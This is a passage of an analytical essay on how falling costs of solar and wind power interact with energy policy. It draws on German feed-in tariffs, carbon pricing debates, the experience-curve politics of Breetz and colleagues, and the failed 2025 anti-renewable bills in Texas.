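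Germany then created a much bigger market. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years. The price was at first about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour (€510 per megawatt-hour), more than ten times the average cost of new solar power today. The governing Social Democrats and Greens passed the law over the opposition of the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats. A utility had already challenged an earlier, weaker version in court, and it lost the case at the European Court of Justice in 2001.

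German electricity customers paid for the scheme through a surcharge on their bills. It rose from about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 6.24 cents in 2014, when a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €218 before tax. The surcharge covered all renewable power, of which solar was only a part. The government exempted energy-intensive companies from most of the charge, so everyone else paid more. It sharply cut the price paid for solar power in 2012 as costs rose, and in 2022 it moved what remained of the surcharge to the federal budget.

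Chinese entrepreneurs, many of whom had trained in Australia, built factories to supply the German market. Chinese state banks and local governments helped them with cheap credit and land. SolarWorld, a German manufacturer with a factory in Oregon, led complaints about unfair Chinese competition in both the United States and Europe. Companies that installed panels wanted to keep buying cheap ones. In 2012 the US Commerce Department put the value of the Chinese subsidies at about 15% of the price of the cells. It imposed duties to match and added further duties for selling below fair value. The European Union set a minimum price for Chinese panels in 2013 and kept it until 2018.

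In Nemet's summary, the United States created the technology, Germany built the market and China made the product cheap. He dates cheap solar power to about 2018, when solar farms began to win contracts against fossil fuels without subsidies. He counts about 35 years in which governments did little with the technology: the 15 after the first commercial cell, the 15 after the American cut, and about five after the financial crisis of 2008. He thinks a steadier effort could have saved about half that time.

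This is one expert's judgement, and nobody can rerun history to check it. We also can't use it to separate the effect of research from that of purchases, since governments neglected both in the 1980s. But the cheap panels came after German customers had paid for a mass market and Chinese companies had built factories to serve it, which is hard to explain if costs fall simply because time passes.

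Earlier political fights therefore gave later governments a new option. A new solar farm in India produces power for about $35 per megawatt-hour, and Indian ministers did not first have to persuade voters to pay €510, as Germans did. Solar power in Germany still costs more than in India, at about $65, because Germany has less sun and higher costs for permits, grid connections and equipment other than the panels.

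Nemet thinks an earlier push might have produced cheap solar power by about 2002, just as China's economy began to grow faster. China built coal plants instead. He now places his hopes in countries such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Nigeria, whose economies may grow quickly over the next 20 years.

### Levelised cost and system cost

Most claims that renewables are cheap refer to levelised cost. For a solar farm, this depends mainly on the cost of building it, how much sun it gets and the cost of financing. IRENA's average farm costs $667 per kilowatt to build and produces about 1.4 megawatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. If the owners need a return of 6% a year over 25 years, the construction cost comes to about $37 per megawatt-hour. If they need 15%, it comes to $74.

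Those two rates come from Michael Liebreich, founder of the company that became BloombergNEF. In *The energy transition's 5 supervillains and 5 superheroes*, a podcast with David Roberts recorded before the 2024 American election, he gave 6% as common in rich countries and 15% as possible in South Africa. A coal or gas plant incurs more of its cost over the years it burns fuel, so high interest rates affect it less. IRENA's figures for 2025 support his point, because the cost of building a solar farm fell by about 6% but the levelised cost did not change, largely because capital had become more expensive.

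Levelised cost also treats a megawatt-hour at noon in June as equal to one on a still night in January. System cost adds the cost of the storage, backup and transmission needed to use the power. IRENA's *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) estimates part of this added cost by calculating what a solar farm would cost if it had to deliver a constant supply all year. The study added panels and batteries to each simulated farm until it could meet 95% of a steady demand.

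For a site near Las Vegas, this raised the cost in 2025 from $43 per megawatt-hour to $113. At good sites in countries with lower building and financing costs, the figure was $54 to $82, down from more than $100 in 2020. The cost climbs faster as the target approaches 100%, because the last batteries added are needed only on the worst few days of the year. Long spells of dull weather affected the result far more than average sunshine did.

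A grid can provide a steady supply at lower cost than a single wind or solar farm. At a windy site in Namibia, meeting the 95% target with turbines and batteries cost $95 per megawatt-hour, and adding solar panels cut that to $60. A country can also draw on dams, neighbouring grids and customers who agree to use less at busy times, so Dardour and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on the cost of evening out the supply. The figures exclude new long-distance power lines, which can be a large expense. Developers like to build where land is cheap, but the people who need the electricity tend to live where land costs more. The geographer Brett Christophers points out that land in Montana or Wyoming costs about 1% as much as in New Jersey.

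Liebreich thinks it is dangerous to say that wind, solar, batteries and electric cars all "got cheap". Adding some solar power to a grid that still has its gas plants is easy, but replacing those plants means supplying electricity when the wind has dropped and the batteries are empty. He expects the last 20 or 30% of the job to cost considerably more than the first 70%. He cited a BloombergNEF estimate that the world will need to double the size of its grids, at a cost of about $21 trillion.

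His other example was heat. American natural gas then cost about $1.80 per million British thermal units, so electricity would have had to cost $6 per megawatt-hour to match that price for the same energy. In Texas, where power is fairly cheap, it cost about $20. Liebreich concluded that clean electricity would not match the price of gas without a carbon price. The comparison is too harsh for houses, since a heat pump can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity and would break even at around $18, but cement kilns don't have this advantage.

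Despite his warning, Liebreich expects the transition to happen, and he said that the last 10% must not dominate the debate about the first 90%. A country that gets a tenth of its power from the sun can build much more solar before it has to deal with a dark, windless week. For that country's government, levelised cost is a fair guide to the next solar farm but a poor guide to the cost of the whole transition.

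### Profitable to build

In the coal-burning country described at the start, power companies had their own reason to build clean plants once clean power was cheaper than coal. Christophers, of Uppsala University, disputes this reasoning in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024). He argues that investors follow profit, which depends on revenue as well as cost, and that renewable power is not very profitable.

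He explained why in Trending Globally's *Can the "free market" solve the climate crisis?* (2025). If the levelised cost of wind power falls from $100 to $15, most of the saving goes to customers, because thousands of companies sell the same electricity and undercut one another. He puts the typical return on a wind or solar farm at 5 to 8% a year, which suits some pension funds, but many other investors can earn more elsewhere.

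Revenue is also hard to predict. A developer may have to borrow 85% of a project's cost, and banks are reluctant to lend when nobody knows what electricity will sell for. This is a particular problem for solar farms because they all produce at the same time. Suppose power sells for $60 per megawatt-hour on average but only $35 at midday, when every panel in the region is running. A farm with a levelised cost of $44 looks profitable at the average price but loses $9 on each megawatt-hour it sells at midday. *Capitalism at a Crossroads* (2025), published by CleanTechnica, a trade outlet that is generally enthusiastic about clean energy, accepts this point and describes how falling costs lead to falling revenues.

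Christophers adds that a new wind farm usually competes with old power stations whose owners paid for them long ago. A wind developer also chooses between building a wind farm and building nothing, not between wind and coal, so it may build nothing even when wind is the cheapest new source of power. He says investment collapsed when governments tried to withdraw their support. His main positive example is China, where state-owned companies, borrowing from state-owned banks, carry out about 95% of wind development.

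Some critics blame the slow pace of construction on the political power of fossil-fuel companies or on poor grid planning. Jacobin's *For a Green Transition, Decommodify Electricity* (2024) reports that Christophers accepts both as part of the explanation but still sees a basic economic barrier. However, Wood Mackenzie's *Are low profits to blame for energy transition lagging* quotes him as saying that returns are low because "there's too much money chasing too few projects," which supports his critics. If so, the immediate problem is a shortage of projects, and faster permits and grid connections might help more than higher profits. His argument is stronger where developers have permits but still cannot get a loan.

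Another reply is that governments can make revenue predictable without paying large subsidies. Under a contract for difference, a government guarantees a solar farm a fixed price, say $44. When the market price is $35, the government pays the farm the missing $9, and when it is $60, the farm pays back $16. IRENA's analysts cite research finding that projects dependent on market prices pay about twice as much for capital as those with long-term contracts, and that well-designed contracts can cut the levelised cost by 30 to 40% through cheaper finance alone. Large companies can sign similar contracts to buy power directly from a wind or solar farm, which Wood Mackenzie's analysts discuss as a possible remedy.

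Batteries also help, because they let a solar farm sell its midday power in the evening. About a quarter of the large-scale solar capacity completed in 2025 came with batteries, roughly six times the share in 2020.

The volume of construction supports both sides. The world added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than the year before, which suggests that many investors are willing to fund it. But China added 440 of those gigawatts, and Christophers can reasonably credit a state-led programme for them. A policy change in China will provide a better test. In 2025 it began to replace guaranteed prices for wind and solar power with market prices, though provincial contracts for difference still give producers some protection. If construction there falls steeply while costs stay low, that will be strong evidence for his view.

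Christophers would prefer public ownership. A government that borrows at 3% can profit from a wind farm that earns 6%, even if large investment funds want a higher return. He admits that many poorer governments could not borrow enough to do this. *Build Public Renewables, Again*, a law review essay on his book, finds his case against relying on private companies persuasive.

The competition that disappoints investors is good for a minister because it passes the savings on to electricity customers. But to keep private companies building, the minister may still have to offer them contracts with a guaranteed price, which voters or taxpayers back. At $44 per megawatt-hour, those backers take on much less risk than German customers did in 2000.

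## How a lower price can change policy

When a clean product becomes cheap, people may buy it without any new law, and a high target may cost a government no more than a low one used to. The growing industry hires workers and lobbyists. Countries that paid nothing towards the fall in price also benefit from it. These four channels often operate at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

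### Adoption without a new law

Politicians have the least to do when people simply buy the new product. In *The political logics of clean energy transitions*, Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) give hybrid cars and efficient light bulbs as examples. Consumers took them up quickly because they did not have to change their habits or wait for new infrastructure.

Sales can then affect policy indirectly. Suppose a government wants to ban a wasteful kind of light bulb that ten million households use. If eight million switch to save money before the ban, it affects only the other two million, and most manufacturers already earn more from the new bulbs. The ban is easier to pass but, like the American bans on coal, it also achieves less.

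Some purchases that look like free market choices depend on an earlier rule. In 2008, Arizona adopted net metering, which lets households sell surplus solar power to the grid at the same price they pay for electricity. The state's main utility had only 900 customers with net metering in January 2009 and almost 16,000 by 2013. Solar panels were getting cheaper worldwide, but these households also benefited from the rule.

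Buyers may also switch too slowly. Eric Beinhocker and Doyne Farmer, two Oxford researchers, are very optimistic about the cost of clean energy. Even so, in *A New Strategy for Climate* (2021), they expected that without major new policies the world would still get a significant part of its energy from fossil fuels well after 2050.

### Higher targets for the same money

Suppose a government is willing to spend $300 million a year on the clean premium. If the premium is $30 per megawatt-hour, this budget covers it for 10 million megawatt-hours of clean power. At $5, the budget covers 60 million, so ministers can announce a target six times as high without taking more political risk. Once the premium reaches zero, the budget no longer limits the target, although the grid still may.

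In *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, Schmidt and Sewerin (2017) used similar reasoning to explain why governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep global warming well below 2°C, after the 2009 Copenhagen summit had largely failed. They accepted that skilful French diplomacy and lessons from Copenhagen had helped, but called technological innovation an additional "decisive factor".

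They argued that cheaper technology changed what governments wanted from climate talks. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, countries negotiated over how to divide a burden, so each had a reason to accept as small a share as possible. By 2015 clean technologies had become cheaper much faster than analysts expected. A prominent 2007 McKinsey study, for example, had greatly overestimated the future cost of renewable energy and left out electric cars. Governments now saw clean technology as a chance to create industries and jobs at home. The Paris Agreement let each country set its own contribution, which it was supposed to raise over time.

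The timing fits, but much else changed between the two summits. An agreement that lets each government choose its own target is easier to sign, and would have been even if solar panels had still cost as much as in 2009. Schmidt and Sewerin did not claim to have tested their explanation. They wrote that systematic studies of how innovation affects policy were largely lacking, and that researchers had yet to establish causal links, test hypotheses quantitatively or make reliable predictions.

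Nicolas Schmid, from the same research group, later looked for the effect in party manifestos. *A comparative and dynamic analysis of political party positions on energy technologies* (Schmid, 2021) examined 136 election manifestos from 23 parties in Germany, France and the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2017. Schmid coded 1,690 statements for or against particular energy technologies and recorded which policies the parties supported.

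Support for renewable energy rose in all three countries. Green, left-wing and centrist parties usually moved first, and centre-right parties followed. In 1987 the German Christian Democrats said only that renewables could contribute more to the energy supply. In 1998 they wanted to double the renewable share of electricity by 2010, in 2005 they proposed at least 12.5%, and by 2009 their goal was 20% by 2020. In 2012 the French National Front called green energy other than hydropower unrealistic and warned that France would need 275,000 wind turbines. Five years later it promised to develop renewable energy on a massive scale.

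Schmid concluded that better and cheaper technology had widened the parties' "menu" of policy options, an idea close to that of a larger feasible policy set. But the parties were more willing to help new industries than to restrict old ones. In Britain, support for restricting established technologies did not grow over the period, and in France the left and right remained divided over such restrictions, mainly because of nuclear power. This suggests that a cheap substitute does not by itself determine what happens to the product it replaces.

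The study also provides weaker evidence about prices than about party promises. Its energy cost data cover only the United States from 2009 to 2019, so they cannot show whether the parties changed their minds when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. A party may raise its target because existing laws have already increased the renewable share, rather than because prices fell. The National Front used the phrase "economic patriotism" in its promise, which suggests that it was thinking about French factories as well as the cost of power. Schmid describes his work as exploratory and says he could not account for public opinion or the parties' ties to industry. He also did not test whether the new promises led to new laws.

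### Jobs and lobbyists

Policy feedback occurs when a policy creates supporters or opponents who then affect later policy. A subsidy for solar panels, for instance, creates installers and investors who will lose money if the next government cancels it. Olson expected small groups like this, with a lot to lose, to organise.

Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should build up such groups before making polluters pay. Their slogan, quoted in E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, was "Carrots buy sticks." They counted 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted a carbon price before 2013. Nearly two-thirds had already adopted a renewable quota or a feed-in tariff, which guarantees a price for renewable power, according to Grist's *Want a global carbon price help out local renewable companies first*.

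To show that the subsidies helped, we would also need to know what share of places without a carbon price had them. If that share was also two-thirds, we could learn nothing from the finding about what leads to a carbon price. Subsidies are usually easier to pass than taxes, so a country whose voters care about the climate would probably adopt them first even if they did nothing to make a carbon price more likely. Any members of the European Union among the 54 are not independent cases, since they share one carbon market. More than a third of the 54 adopted a carbon price without first adopting subsidies.

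Individual politicians have responded to new industries. Beinhocker and Farmer mention Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate. They thought he would probably never support a carbon tax, but he worked hard to bring more electric car production to Kentucky, his home state. As CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis* notes, Meckling's group also accepted that subsidising an industry may be less efficient than taxing pollution. They argue that the extra cost builds political support for later.

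This channel depends on the size of the industry, and a lower price does not always make an industry richer. If competition forces solar companies to pass most of the savings on to customers, as Christophers argues, the companies may employ many more people and still have little profit to spend on lobbying.

### Effects in other countries

Researchers have long studied how governments copy one another's policies. Schmidt and Sewerin pointed out that researchers had paid much less attention to how one country's policy can change another country's politics by making a product cheaper. One example is solar power in India, which German subsidies helped make cheap.

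Breetz and her co-authors suggest, as an idea for future research, that some countries have a "comparative political advantage" in subsidising new technologies, while others may be better at imposing costs on old ones. For example, where industry and unions have a formal role in making policy, governments may find it easier to agree on subsidies than on taxes.

A fall in world prices can also undermine a domestic policy. Ontario, Canada, guaranteed generous prices for solar power just as panels were getting much cheaper. Its auditor general found that some projects were earning returns of 23% instead of the intended 11%. The mistake probably cost almost C$1 billion. Ontario had also required towns to accept wind farms, and more than 50 local groups formed to oppose them. The province abandoned the scheme in 2012.

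### Making dirty energy expensive or clean energy cheap

A government can close the price gap between clean and dirty energy by making clean energy cheaper or dirty energy more expensive. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging polluters for the harm they do to others. A carbon price applies this idea to greenhouse gases, and many economists prefer it because it gives everyone a reason to look for the cheapest way to cut emissions.

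Beinhocker and Farmer contrast two strategies, "make the dirty stuff expensive" and "make the clean stuff cheap." They wrote after the Glasgow climate summit of November 2021, where more than 35 countries, including the United States, China and India, promised to work on lowering the cost of clean technology so that it would be the most affordable choice in power, road transport, hydrogen, steel and agriculture by 2030.

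They blame the poor record of carbon prices mainly on lobbying. In the 1990s the United States used tradable permits to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Most of that gas came from power companies, but carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, so oil companies, steelmakers, carmakers, airlines, farmers and their banks all have reasons to resist a price on it.

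Lobbyists can also weaken a carbon price without defeating it. Under pressure from industry and coal-dependent countries such as Poland, the European Union issued too many permits when it set up its carbon market, and the price stayed low. Sweden had the highest carbon price in the world, at $126 a tonne, but applied it to only about 40% of its emissions.

Voters often dislike carbon prices too, especially when they do not trust the government. In France, more than 78% of people considered the environment a major concern, but a higher fuel tax led to the yellow-vest protests.

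Carbon pricing had achieved little by 2021, according to Beinhocker and Farmer's figures. The European carbon price had ranged from about €5 to €35 a tonne for most of its history, and over 15 years the market had cut emissions by only 3.8% compared with what would probably have happened without it. There were 61 carbon pricing schemes in operation or planned, but by their calculation only 0.8% of the world's emissions faced a price high enough to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement.

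The European price has since risen, and companies now pay more than twice the highest price in Beinhocker and Farmer's range. It averaged €74.40 in 2025, according to LSEG (2026), a financial data company. S&P Global reported that it passed €90 at the start of 2026 and then dropped sharply when politicians intervened. The average for the year up to 31 August was €78.27, according to RiEnergia (2026), an Italian energy publication. In late August, S&P Global's analysts expected a price of €80 to €86 for the rest of the year.

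Governments also earn a lot from the carbon market. *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (Silva, 2026) reports that permit auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The 3.3% fall in industrial emissions that year does not show what the carbon price achieved, because emissions also fall when factories produce less.

A fairly high carbon price can last for several years, at least where companies pay it directly and voters seldom see it, but the lobbying continues. In 2026 the European Commission proposed keeping surplus permits in reserve instead of cancelling them. In November a leaked compromise offered industry concessions on free permits and foreign carbon credits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

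Europe's planned second carbon market will be a harder test because it covers fuel for cars and home heating. The EU has already postponed it by a year (CemNet, *EU ETS II postponed one year*, 2025). Auctions should begin on 18 January 2027 (Jakubowski, *EEX to launch EU ETS2 auction and spot contracts in January 2027*, 2026). In late November 2026, eight governments were still arguing against further delay (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026).

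The two strategies also work together. In the coal-burning country described earlier, suppose an old coal plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour. If new clean power costs $90, the government needs a carbon price above $55 to make it cheaper than the old plant. If clean power costs $50, a carbon price just above $15 is enough. For each dollar engineers cut from the cost of clean power, the carbon price the government has to defend also falls by a dollar. Without a carbon price, clean power would have to cost less than $35 to close the plant.

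Beinhocker and Farmer still support carbon prices, and say that governments should raise the cost of dirty energy whenever they can. But they think policies that create demand for clean products have a better record and are more popular. *Ten Principles for Policymaking in the Energy Transition* (2022) likewise credits the success of wind, solar and electric cars to governments that chose these technologies and supported them directly.

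That popularity may not last through the expensive early years. Beinhocker and Farmer list clean energy requirements for utilities and emissions rules for industry among useful policies, but these can raise prices at first, as Germany's surcharge did.

### Why conflict grows in the middle

Breetz and colleagues divide a technology's progress down the experience curve into three stages, each with its own politics.

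| Stage | Cost of the new technology | Common policies | Typical politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Far above that of the old one | Research, trial projects, early subsidies | Incumbents have little to fear |
| Middle | Low enough for a first market | Larger subsidies, quotas, standards | Incumbents begin to fight |
| Bottom | Competitive with the old one, or lower | Grids, storage, market reform | Less conflict over the product, more over the system around it |

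While a technology is still expensive, subsidies can help politicians avoid a fight. The German Social Democrats, who governed with the Greens from 1998, relied on the support of industrial workers and coal unions. When the coalition raised energy taxes in 1999, it gave heavy industry discounts of up to 80% and exempted coal. Subsidies for renewable energy were easier to agree on because they promised new jobs without immediately threatening existing ones.

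Norway's government used the same method with less success. Between 2007 and 2012 it invested more than $850 million in capturing carbon dioxide, largely to settle an argument within the governing coalition over a new gas power plant. The plant opened on schedule, but the government abandoned the full-scale capture project there in 2013.

Conflict grows in the middle stage because incumbents start to lose enough money to justify fighting back. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at a profit of $10 each. If solar power takes 0.5% of its sales, the utility loses $500,000 a year, and a $2 million campaign against solar would cost four times that. If solar takes 10%, the utility loses $10 million a year, and the same campaign is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing one year's losses.

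Companies do not know which new technologies will succeed, and they have other things to lobby about, so a utility may not fight a rival technology early, while it has few supporters. Carmakers similarly paid little attention in 1990, when California first required them to sell zero-emission cars, because they were busy with a larger set of pollution rules. Many later spent years fighting the requirement in court.

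Arizona followed this pattern closely. In 2008 its main utility supported net metering, apart from some details, and said that solar customers might benefit the grid. By 2012 about 500 households a month were installing panels. That year the utility began to back candidates for its regulatory commission who opposed solar power. After they won, the commission ended $40 million a year in solar incentives and added monthly charges for customers with panels. Installations then slowed sharply.

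Ohio's House of Representatives passed a renewable energy requirement unanimously in 2008. Within a few years, utilities with unprofitable coal plants were campaigning against it. The state froze the requirement and dropped its solar quota. It also changed the rules on how far wind turbines must stand from other property, which blocked almost all new wind farms even though wind power could compete with coal on price.

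Similar attacks failed in California, where earlier policies had created renewable energy companies with enough influence to defend those policies. Of these cases, this one best supports Meckling's argument. But the companies also had other advantages. California had paid public-interest groups since 1981 to take part in utility regulation hearings, and the utilities had lost much of their influence after an electricity crisis and a deadly gas pipeline explosion.

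Once the new technology is clearly cheaper, opponents have a harder case, because blocking it costs customers money. Solar and wind companies also no longer need large subsidies, which removes a common complaint. However, a grid with a lot of solar needs other sources that can start quickly at sunset. California passed a storage requirement in 2010, while batteries were still expensive, and in 2015 began difficult talks with other states about a shared grid. Batteries then had to go through the early stages of their own experience curve.

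Breetz and her co-authors drew on more than 300 interviews, so they knew these disputes well. But they chose the nine cases to illustrate their theory and do not claim the cases are typical. Only one of the nine is at the bottom of the curve, where a supporter of the substitution claim would most want evidence.

### Whether support can stop

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, a 2012 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, makes the best-known argument that support can be temporary. In its model, an economy uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. Researchers choose to improve whichever input they expect to bring them more profit.

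If clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, researchers tend to work on the more advanced one because it has a larger market. An economy that starts with better dirty technology will therefore keep improving it. A government can change this by subsidising clean research or taxing the dirty input. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, researchers will continue to work on it for their own profit, and the government can stop intervening.

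The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, written *ε*, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change:

clean use / dirty use = (clean price / dirty price)^(−ε), up to a constant

If the clean input becomes half as expensive relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty use doubles when *ε* is 1 and rises eightfold when *ε* is 3.

But better clean technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy may use more of both inputs. Once clean technology is far ahead and dirty technology has stopped improving, the use of the dirty input is roughly proportional to

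A^(1 − (1 − α)ε)

where *A* is the productivity of clean technology and *α* is the share of machines in the cost of producing each input. If *α* is one-third, the turning point is at *ε* = 1.5. When *ε* is 3, each doubling of clean productivity cuts dirty use by half, so temporary support is enough. When *ε* is 1.2, each doubling raises dirty use by about 15%, and the government has to keep intervening.

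A single value of *ε* is unlikely to be right for electricity, because solar power replaces coal power much more easily at noon than on a winter night. As the share of solar power grows, panels alone can replace less of the remaining coal power. Batteries and power lines make solar power a better substitute for coal power, so a government may need to support them after it has stopped subsidising panels. The model also leaves out lobbying, so its government can keep a tax or subsidy for exactly as long as necessary. Ohio did not manage to do this with its renewable energy requirement.

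A review of how clean technologies have grown is less encouraging about ending support. *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action* (Jewell, Cherp and colleagues, 2026), published in March in *Nature Reviews Earth and Environment*, divides that growth into four phases. At first, growth is erratic and many attempts fail. It then accelerates as the technology brings larger economic and political rewards. Later, new barriers hold growth back and it fluctuates around a peak rate, until finally those barriers stop it. Jewell and her colleagues were surprised to find that supporting policies do not necessarily become smaller or simpler as a technology matures.

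This does not refute Acemoglu's model, which shows when a government could stop supporting a technology, because the review describes what governments have done. A government might keep supporting a mature technology because new obstacles appear, such as a shortage of power lines, or because the industry has become powerful enough to protect its subsidies. Breetz and her colleagues warn that successful newcomers may become incumbents and defend policies that no longer make sense.

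These explanations lead to different advice. If the problem is a shortage of power lines, a government that ends all support will slow construction even when solar panels are very cheap. If the problem is lobbying, the government can end the subsidy and companies will keep building, but it would first have to overcome the lobbying of an industry that its policies helped create.

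## Whether low prices withstand political opposition

Opponents of wind and solar power can end subsidies, refuse permits or organise neighbours against projects. A low price helps a good deal when a subsidy ends, but much less when an official refuses a permit or a county objects to a project. Suppose a solar farm can produce power for $50 per megawatt-hour, a new gas plant can produce it for $60, and the government pays the solar farm a subsidy of $15 per megawatt-hour. If the subsidy ends, the solar farm still undercuts the gas plant by $10. If the government refuses the farm a permit, it can't supply any power, even if engineers cut its cost to $5.

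### Three Texas bills

In 2025, Texas had plenty of cheap renewable power and a Republican-controlled government. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the state's main grid, takes power from the plants with the lowest fuel costs first. Wind turbines and solar panels use no fuel, so they can usually sell what they produce. According to *Texas sharpens attacks on solar power* (Webb, 2026), solar supplied about 2% of the grid's power in 2020 and about 14% in 2025, when it overtook coal for the first time.

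That spring, Republican state senators promoted three bills against wind and solar power.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| SB 819 | Lois Kolkhorst | State permits for wind and solar plants of 10 megawatts or more, with fees, local hearings and minimum distances from property lines and houses |
| SB 388 | Phil King | At least half of new capacity from plants that can run on demand, not counting batteries; companies that fell short would have to buy credits |
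| SB 715 | Kevin Sparks | Backup power for existing wind and solar plants when they are not running, or a fine |

As filed with the Texas Legislature, SB 819 required a permit for wind and solar plants but not for a gas plant on the same site. At a hearing, Kolkhorst proposed keeping wind turbines 3,000 feet from property lines, Inside Climate News reported in *Bills That Could Have Hurt Renewable Energy Die in Texas Legislature*. A square plot would then have to be at least 6,000 feet on each side, or about 826 acres, to hold one turbine. When another senator asked about oil pump jacks, Kolkhorst said they had to be 200 feet away, which is possible on a square plot of less than four acres. The Senate later relaxed some of the bill's stricter terms, but lawyers quoted by ESG Dive, a trade outlet, still expected it to change renewable development significantly.

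SB 388 would have tied new wind and solar plants to new gas plants. It would have applied to capacity installed after 1 January 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Texas legislation looks to limit renewables and encourage natural gas production*. In April 2026, developers were asking to connect about 160 gigawatts of solar power and 60 gigawatts of gas to ERCOT's grid. If they had to match each gigawatt of solar with one of gas, they could build only 60 gigawatts of the solar, however cheap it was, even if they built every proposed gas plant. Many proposed projects never go ahead, and wind farms would have needed some of the same gas. Gas turbines were also in short supply.

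All three bills passed the Senate. House leaders then declined to schedule them for a vote before the session ended, according to The Hill's *Anti-renewable bills die quietly in GOP-controlled Texas Legislature*. Inside Climate News reports instead that SB 715 never left committee.

Some of the strongest opposition came from the oil and gas industry, which the bills might have seemed to favour. The Texas Oil and Gas Association has more than 4,000 members, who produce over 90% of the state's oil and gas. Some buy wind and solar power to run their operations, and they feared that SB 715 would close the plants that supplied them. The Texas Tribune's *Lawmakers passed bills this session to boost the state power grid* noted that gas trade groups also opposed the backup requirement. Yet Sparks runs a family oil and gas company, and Kolkhorst's family distributes fuel.

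Rural Texans also had reasons to object to SB 819. Of the 126 people who registered to speak on the bill, 103 opposed it. Mike Ollinger, a rancher who operates a wind farm, told senators that small counties without oil or gas needed the tax revenue. The Republican chair of the House Energy Resources Committee represented a district that expected $293 million in local taxes from renewable energy, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

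The bills did have supporters outside the Senate. Far-right advocacy groups backed the package, and an association of landowners interested in wildlife supported SB 819. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that wind and solar cost the state an extra $2 billion a year because other plants had to start and stop to fill the gaps.

Organised lobbying stopped the bills, but price helps explain who did the lobbying. An oil company that buys cheap solar power loses money if the solar farm closes. Texas opened its electricity industry to competition about 25 years ago, so many large customers can buy cheap power without owning the old plants it displaces. In Ohio, utilities with unprofitable coal plants led a successful campaign against renewable energy. Wind power was competitive in both states, but more of the powerful companies in Texas gained from it.

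The timing is weaker evidence that low prices protected the industry. A similar permit bill passed the Texas Senate in 2023 but never received a House hearing, according to UT Law CLE course material for lawyers. By 2025 solar power had a larger share of the market and faced stronger attacks, as Breetz and her colleagues would expect when a newcomer is taking sales from incumbents. ERCOT also expected electricity demand to nearly double within six years, so legislators who wanted new plants quickly had a reason to keep solar even if it was no cheaper than gas.

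We also don't know how the full House would have voted, because a few leaders kept the bills off the calendar. That suited members who didn't want to choose publicly between party activists and local businesses. Polling by a conservative group that favours renewables found that even most Texas Republicans opposed restrictions, but few of those voters took part in the hearings.

Renewable energy companies kept their freedom to build but gained no climate policy. The same legislature added $5 billion to a fund that makes low-interest loans for power plants, but renewable companies do not qualify for the loans. Genovese (2026), in *Climate Action and Energy Transitions*, argues that the growth of clean industries does not automatically produce political power for climate action, because those industries may want more demand for electricity but not limits on emissions. For example, some of the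 Texas companies that defended solar power use it to produce oil.

### The next attempt in Texas

After the bills failed, the opposition moved to state agencies. In April 2026, the Public Utility Commission sent a solar and battery project proposed by El Paso Electric to an administrative judge, after one commissioner questioned whether it would meet the region's needs for long enough. The attorney general announced a fraud investigation of four rooftop solar companies. Michael Webber, an energy professor at the University of Texas, told Webb that people who earn money from renewable projects have less opportunity to object when agencies act than when legislators do. If he is right, the coalition that stopped the bills is less effective before regulators.

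Cheap power had also drawn a new objection. At a Senate hearing in August, a director of NRG Energy, which owns gas plants, said that low prices during a heatwave gave investors a reason to retire such plants, according to Inside Climate News' *As Solar and Batteries Dominate in Texas*. ERCOT had more than 20 gigawatts to spare on 22 July, when demand exceeded 91 gigawatts. But at about 9 p.m. on the record day, after the sun had set, plants that burn fuel were meeting close to 90% of demand. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, warned that the spare capacity would be gone in two or three years if developers kept adding little except renewables.

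This concern about system cost is reasonable, but it does not by itself justify a quota. King asked at the hearing whether half of new capacity should have to be dispatchable, so that operators can turn it up or down on demand. Texas could instead pay any plant or battery that supplies power when it is scarce. Vegas and the commission's chair both wanted long-term incentives for gas, but Vegas said a quota would be a significant change of policy.

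Kolkhorst offered another justification, telling the commission's chair that Texas would never have had so many renewables without federal tax credits and that she wanted to use every available tool to support gas. "Sometimes distortion deserves distortion," she said. She also told a lobbyist for oil, chemical and manufacturing companies that federal taxpayers had paid for the cheap power those companies loved. The lobbyist replied that her groups had opposed the tax credits. Supporters of rival technologies may therefore demand compensation long after public money has made a technology cheap.

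The Texas legislature that meets on 12 January 2027 will have a newly Democratic House and a Senate still held by Republicans. In November 2026, Democrats won the House for the first time in more than two decades, and voters removed Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick (Downey, 2026, *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave*). Their successors, Gina Hinojosa and Vikki Goodwin, are also Democrats, and both chose Republicans to help with the handover (Guo and Serrano, 2026, *Texas’ new Democratic leaders tap GOP to steer transitions*).

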